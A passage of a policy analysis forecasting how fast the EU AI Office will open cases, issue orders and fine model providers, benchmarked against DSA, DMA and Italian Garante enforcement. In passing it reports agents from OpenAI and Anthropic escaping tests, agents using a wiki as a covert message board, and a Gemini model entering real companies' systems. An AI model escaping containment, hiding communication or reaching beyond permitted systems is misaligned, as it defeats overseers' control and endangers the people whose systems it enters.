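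How much this delays AI cases will depend on whether the developer also wants the problem solved. A company whose agents escape from a test loses customers' trust and may face lawsuits, so it has its own reasons to fix the weakness quickly. But if the Commission wanted longer safety tests before each release, the company would lose sales to rivals and have the same reason to delay as a platform with a profitable feature. The AI Office would also have less to threaten the company with than the DSA teams have, because it cannot impose daily payments on model providers. In a negotiation as long as Meta's, the developer might replace the model before the two sides agreed.

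Zenner and Koomen propose legal deadlines for each stage of a case, modelled on the limits of 12 to 15 months that the EU adopted in 2025 for cross-border data protection cases. Deadlines would help keep cases from drifting inside the Commission. But a company could exploit a deadline by waiting until the last weeks to offer safeguards, when officials would have the least time to check whether they work.

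## Forecasting how fast the AI Office will act

The AI Office sent its first formal letters 22 days after its powers began, but its first fine may take more than two years. A forecast therefore has to specify which step it predicts, because each step has its own preconditions and minimum time.

| Event | What must come first | Shortest time the rules allow | Status on 4 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
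| Request for information | Nothing | One day | First sent on 24 August |
| Access decision | Consultation of the AI Board | Days | None announced |
| Binding order | A chance for the provider to comment, except in emergencies | About two weeks, or days in an emergency | None announced |
| Opened proceeding | Suspicion of conduct that can lead to a fine | One day | Reportedly planned |
| Preliminary findings | Normally an opened proceeding | The day the case opens | None announced |
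| Fine | Preliminary findings and at least 21 days for a reply | About a month | None |

The legal minimum periods are a poor guide to how long real cases take. The DSA gives a platform at least 14 days to answer preliminary findings, yet the quickest DSA fine came 574 days after the case opened. The Commission doesn't have to announce most of these steps, so the forecasts cover only events that become public.

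### The two laws at the same age

A fair comparison starts on the first day that companies had duties and the Commission could enforce them. For the first DSA platforms that was 25 August 2023, and for model providers it was 2 August 2026. 4 December 2026 is therefore day 124 for the AI Office, equivalent to 27 December 2023 under the DSA. The table shows where the DSA's early milestones would fall on the AI Office's calendar.

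| DSA milestone | Day | Same day for the AI Office | What the AI Office did |
|---|---|---|---|
| First request for information | 48 | 19 September 2026 | Sent its first requests on day 22 |
| First opened case | 115 | 25 November 2026 | Had announced none by day 124 |
| Sixth opened case | 265 | 24 April 2027 | Still ahead |
| First preliminary findings | 322 | 20 June 2027 | Still ahead |
| First binding commitments | 346 | 14 July 2027 | Still ahead |
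| First fine | 833 | 12 November 2028 | Still ahead |

The AI Office was quicker with its first requests and wrote to more than 30 companies, while the Commission had written to ten platforms under the Digital Services Act by the end of 2023. The AI Office is slightly behind on opening cases. If the Commission opens proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic in December or January, as Bloomberg's sources expect, the first case will come at most 67 days later than the one against X, counting from when each law became enforceable.

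The Office was slower to ask formally about a particular event than the Commission was under the DSA. The Commission sent X its first DSA request, about illegal content connected with the Hamas attack on Israel of 7 October 2023, five days after the attack. The Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic specific questions about their escaped agents on day 96 of its powers, although the incidents had become public before those powers began. Informal talks partly made up for the delay.

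The AI Office had no enforcement powers for the first 365 days after model providers' duties began on 2 August 2025, so counting from that date mostly measures the lawmakers' timetable. It also makes the Office look much slower than DSA enforcement. On that count, 4 December 2026 is day 489. By day 489 under the DSA, the Commission had opened eight cases, sent X preliminary findings and made TikTok's commitments on TikTok Lite binding.

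Quick requests are weak evidence of how long a case will take. On 2 December 2026, the first day of the EU's ban on AI tools that undress people, the Commission sent DSA requests to Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). It could prepare those letters in advance because it knew the date. The Commission also sent Snapchat an early DSA request, but opened a case against it only 867 days later.

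### A first estimate for a fine

Suppose the Commission opens cases against OpenAI and Anthropic on 1 January 2027, in the middle of the period Bloomberg's sources gave. The survival method used for the DSA cases estimates the chance of a fine by the time these cases reach the ages at which the three DSA cases led to fines.

| Age of the case | Date, if opened on 1 January 2027 | Chance of a fine in one case | Chance of at least one fine in two unrelated cases |
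|---|---|---|---|
| 574 days | 28 July 2028 | 13% | 25% |
| 718 days | 19 December 2028 | 29% | 50% |
| 858 days | 8 May 2029 | 45% | 70% |

The last column assumes that the outcomes of the cases are independent. If each of two cases has a 29 percent chance of a fine, the chance that neither leads to one is 0.71 × 0.71, or about 50 percent.

The cases against OpenAI and Anthropic would be linked, because the same officials would run both and both depend on whether the AI Act covers a test inside a laboratory. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led its negotiations on the Act, say that the rules do not apply to research and testing, according to the AFP report *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* in The New Indian Express. The Commission rejects that claim, but if it came to doubt its position, both cases would stall.

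### Four adjustments

The AI Act differs from the DSA in ways that could speed up or delay a first fine. The forecast adjusts for these differences from a starting date of 19 December 2028, by which two unrelated cases would have a 50 percent chance of producing a first fine.

| Difference from the DSA | Adjustment | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Few providers, so few cases | 80 days later | Halfway between one case and two unrelated ones |
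| Direct access to models | 30 days earlier | Judgement |
| Powers usable before a case opens | 63 days earlier | Longer questioning before opening than in the X case |
| Scarce staff | 75 days later | About one-sixth more staff per company under the DSA |
| Total | 62 days later | 19 February 2029 |

**Few providers.** The Commission had seven DSA cases open at the end of 2024, and any of them could have produced the first fine. The AI Office may have only two, with much in common. Halfway between the table's two estimates, the chance of a fine reaches 50 percent about 80 days later, in March 2029. More cases would bring that date forward. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) counts Google as a third candidate, because it disclosed in September that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three real companies during a security test. ECO reports that Virkkunen also told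 journalists in Lisbon she knew of incidents at companies other than OpenAI and Anthropic.

Direct access to models might save the AI Office about a month, though that is a guess and the true effect could easily be zero. A test could replace a round of written questions, and more than ten weeks passed between the August letters and the November ones. But the incident cases depend less on what the models can do than on how the companies isolated them, which the Office would learn from logs and staff messages. A dispute over the test results could also use up the time saved.

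The Commission questioned X for 67 days before opening the first DSA case. If it opens AI Act cases on 1 January, 130 days will have passed since the first letters, so officials should have done about two months more work than before the X case. This assumes that OpenAI and Anthropic received letters in August, which is uncertain. Cornelißen, citing Agence Europe, wrote that the letters went mainly to companies not yet in informal contact with the Office.

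**Scarce staff.** The Commission had about seven DSA staff per company, while the AI Office has five to seven per developer. At six per developer, each official has about one-sixth more work. Half of the DSA cases reached preliminary findings within 451 days, so a proportional delay would add about 75 days. The delay may be longer, because specialists who can test models are harder to replace than lawyers. AFP reported that the Office had about 125 staff in October, below the 145 reported in July. The two figures probably count different groups, but they don't suggest rapid growth.

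The adjustments nearly cancel out, and each is smaller than the uncertainty in the DSA figures, where the 95 percent interval for a fine within two years runs from zero to 64 percent.

### Why the first fine may concern something simpler

The first fine on a model provider might not concern escaped agents. Many of the August letters were about copyright and training data. If a recipient still refuses to publish its training summary, the Commission would have to prove that the document is missing and that the company was at least negligent. Proving that a company gave a false answer to a request would also take less technical evidence than proving that its risk assessment was poor. In 2017 the Commission fined Facebook 110 million euros for misleading it during the review of the WhatsApp takeover, about five months after sending Facebook its objections.

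On 5 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board. Two days later the Commission said it had received an incident report about this. Cornelißen writes that the Commission would not say when the report arrived, and that OpenAI's leadership had reportedly known for weeks. In a case over late reporting, the dates would be easy to establish, but it would be harder to show that misuse of a wiki was a "serious incident", since the Act's definition requires serious harm.

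A reasonable guess is that there is a 20 percent chance that a simple breach leads to a fine by the end of 2028. The adjusted estimate for the two incident cases is about 44 percent by then. The combined chance of a fine is about 55 percent, because the chance that neither route produces one is 0.56 × 0.80, or 45 percent.

Political reluctance slightly lowers the chance of a first fine over an AI model by the end of 2028, to about even. An EU official told AFP anonymously that the bloc may hesitate to use its full powers against American firms because Europe depends on their technology. The DSA figures already reflect some political pressure, so a large reduction would count it twice.

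### The Digital Markets Act: fines in thirteen months

Enforcement of the Digital Markets Act (DMA) shows how fast the same Commission can act. The first companies had to comply with the Act's main duties from 7 March 2024. On 25 March the Commission opened cases against Apple, Meta and Alphabet, Google's parent company. It sent Apple and Meta preliminary findings about three months later, and on 23 April 2025 it fined Apple 500 million euros and Meta 200 million.

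The two fines came 394 days after the cases opened, 180 days sooner than the quickest DSA fine. At that speed, a case opened on 1 January 2027 would end on 30 January 2028.

Breaches of the DMA are easier to prove than breaches of a duty to assess risks. Apple's case concerned rules that stopped app developers from freely telling customers about cheaper offers outside its App Store, and officials could read those rules in its contracts. Meta's case concerned the choice it gave users between paying for its services and accepting personalised advertising. The Commission still needed a year for each case, with a 12-month target in law and staff who knew antitrust procedure well.

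Another DMA case, opened against Google in March 2024, was slower. It took about 28 months if, as seems likely, it ended with the 890 million euro fine in July 2026. The DMA is therefore a good guide to how long the AI Office would take over a missing training summary, but not over a disputed safety test. A fine on a model provider before the end of 2027 would require a simple breach and a case opened soon, so the chance is about one in ten.

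### Italy's order against ChatGPT

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, took the fastest well-known European action against an AI developer. On 30 March 2023, ten days after a leak of ChatGPT users' data, it ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy. The authority's president signed the order alone under an urgency rule, and the other members approved it afterwards. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy the day after the order.

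On 11 April the Garante listed what OpenAI had to change before the order would end. OpenAI restored the service on 28 April, 29 days after the order, with more information about its use of data, a form for objecting to the use of personal data in training, and an age check for Italian users.

The Garante took far longer to impose a fine. It announced one of 15 million euros on 20 December 2024, 631 days after the order, and the Court of Rome annulled it in 2026. The changes from April 2023 did not depend on the fine, so the order had more effect.

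The AI Office could move as fast as the Garante only in an emergency. The Garante used an explicit power in EU data protection law to limit data processing, whereas the legal basis for the Commission to order interim measures against a model is disputed. Withdrawing a model completely would also affect 27 countries instead of one, and the Commission would have to expect Washington to react.

The Garante's order against DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, shows that a quick order does not guarantee a quick result when the developer does little business in Europe. In January 2025 the Garante sent the company questions, and two days later it ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data. DeepSeek had replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. Its app disappeared from Italian app stores, but people could still reach its website.

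### Dates for orders and other steps

The Commission issued its first order to end a breach of the DSA in its decision fining X. If the AI Office followed the same path, it would issue its first order with its first fine. Based on the three DSA cases, that would happen between July 2028 and May 2029.

The AI Act allows the Commission to act earlier, by issuing an order without opening a case or by making a developer's promises binding. In a single DSA case, the chance of a binding decision (a fine or commitments) by day 574 was 29 percent. Two unrelated cases would have had a 50 percent chance of producing at least one by then. For cases opened on 1 January 2027, day 574 falls in July 2028. Since an order needs no opened case, the 574 days can be counted from the AI Office's first letters, 130 days earlier, which moves the date to March 2028. Adding the 75 days for scarce staff gives early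 June 2028.

An earlier order is quite possible, since the Commission could demand a missing training summary in 2027 without evaluating the model. For safety problems, it must either test the model first or justify a restriction. The first safety order would probably concern hacking, since Virkkunen said in October that the current risks were mainly in cybersecurity, according to AWP's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*.

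US export controls can complicate access decisions in a way that has no parallel in the DSA cases. AFP reports that the EU took months to test Anthropic's Mythos because of US export control orders, and an EU official said the problem could arise again. If American law forbade a company to share its model, the company could argue that its refusal was not negligent, and the Commission might be unable to fine it.

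The next table gives a judgement of when each event will happen. Each event has a one in ten chance of happening by its "early" date and a nine in ten chance of happening by its "late" date.

| First public event | Early | Even chance by | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened proceeding | December 2026 | January 2027 | September 2027 |
| Access decision | February 2027 | End of 2027 | After 2030 |
| Preliminary findings | June 2027 | End of 2027 | Mid-2029 |
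| Binding order or binding commitments | April 2027 | Mid-2028 | After 2030 |
| Fine | End of 2027 | End of 2028 | After 2030 |

The forecast date for preliminary findings is based on the DSA cases, 40 percent of which reached that stage within a year. With two unrelated cases, the chance that at least one would do so is 64 percent, and the midpoint of the two figures is 52 percent. The date for an access decision has the weakest basis, because the DSA has no close equivalent.

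Officials, lawyers and analysts have mostly published predictions about the next step in enforcement rather than the final outcome. Bloomberg's sources gave a month for opening cases. Virkkunen said only that investigations were possible after the first requests, and noted that several US states were already investigating. Cornelißen thinks a recall unlikely. In May, Christoph treated the DSA's early cases as the closest precedent, but pointed out that the DSA team had more staff and years of experience from competition law. None of them gave a date or probability for a fine.

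### Case length against model lifetime

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, calculated in 2026 that the lead among the most capable models changes about every seven weeks. If a case opened in January 2027 ended in a fine 780 days later, in February 2029, the lead would have changed about 16 times at that rate. The Temu case, the quickest to end in a DSA fine, lasted long enough for nearly 12 changes.

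The faster steps fit better into the seven-week cycle of lead changes. A three-week deadline for access takes less than half a cycle, and the gap between the August and November letters was about one and a half cycles. A binding order in June 2028 would come 13 lead changes after the first letters, which is too slow for a danger that only one model poses.

Businesses may keep using a model for a year or more after a rival overtakes it, because they have built products on it or because it is cheaper. The developer may also keep training the same base model, and under the Commission's guidelines the later versions count as the same model. The seven-week figure therefore exaggerates how quickly a case becomes moot. A better measure would be how long each model stays available in the EU.

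Delay matters more when a case concerns a single model than when it concerns a developer's methods. If a model gives dangerous help with a virus, a fine two years later may concern a product that nobody uses any more. Poor isolation of test machines, however, can affect every model a developer tests until it changes its methods. The OpenAI and Anthropic cases concern methods, so they could still be worth finishing even if they take a long time. The Commission can also write an order about tests so that it applies to later models.

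### Whether a slow fine matters

Suppose a developer expects a fine of 600 million euros in two years. If it discounts future costs at 10 percent a year, the fine is equivalent to paying about 496 million today, or 17 percent less. If it also thinks there is only a one in four chance of a fine, the expected cost falls much further, to about 124 million. A slow but reliable fine would therefore deter companies much more than a quick one they doubted would ever come.

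For a fast-growing developer, delay can even raise the maximum fine, because the maximum depends on turnover in the year before the decision. The argument for accepting slow fines is therefore fairly good, as long as requests and orders work quickly. The Italian case supports this argument, but it is only one case, and OpenAI had good reason to return to the Italian market.

The weakness in this argument is that the AI Office can issue requests and orders quickly but depends on a slow fining procedure to enforce them. Without daily payments, a company that ignores an order faces only a new fining procedure. If it expects that procedure to take two years, it may keep a profitable model on the market and risk the fine. The first fine for disobeying a request or an order will therefore matter more than its size suggests, and the Commission should finish such a case as soon as it can, even while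 a harder safety case is still running.

### What should change the forecast

Some developments in 2027 would give good reason to revise these dates:

- **No opened case by the end of April.** The first fine would move back by at least four months, and the chance of one by the end of 2028 would fall to about 35 percent. An opening in January would change nothing, because the forecast already assumes it.
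- **Preliminary findings by the end of July.** This would match the speed of the X case. The three DSA fines followed the findings by 304 to 511 days, so a fine would most likely come between May and December 2028.
- **A case about a missing document or a false answer.** The DMA would become the better guide, with a fine about 13 months after the opening.
- **A structured dialogue that leads to commitments.** The chance of a fine over the summer incidents would fall by perhaps half, while the first binding measure could come within months, as it did for TikTok Lite.
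- **A court ruling against the fine on X.** If the judges demanded more proof, officials would probably spend several more months on their first model case. A ruling on X's corporate structure would matter less for OpenAI and Anthropic.
- **New American tariff threats.** The DMA fines on Apple and Meta suggest a delay of months, not an abandoned case.
- **Serious harm in Europe from an escaped agent.** The Commission could then order a restriction within days or weeks, and the dates for orders in the table would no longer apply.
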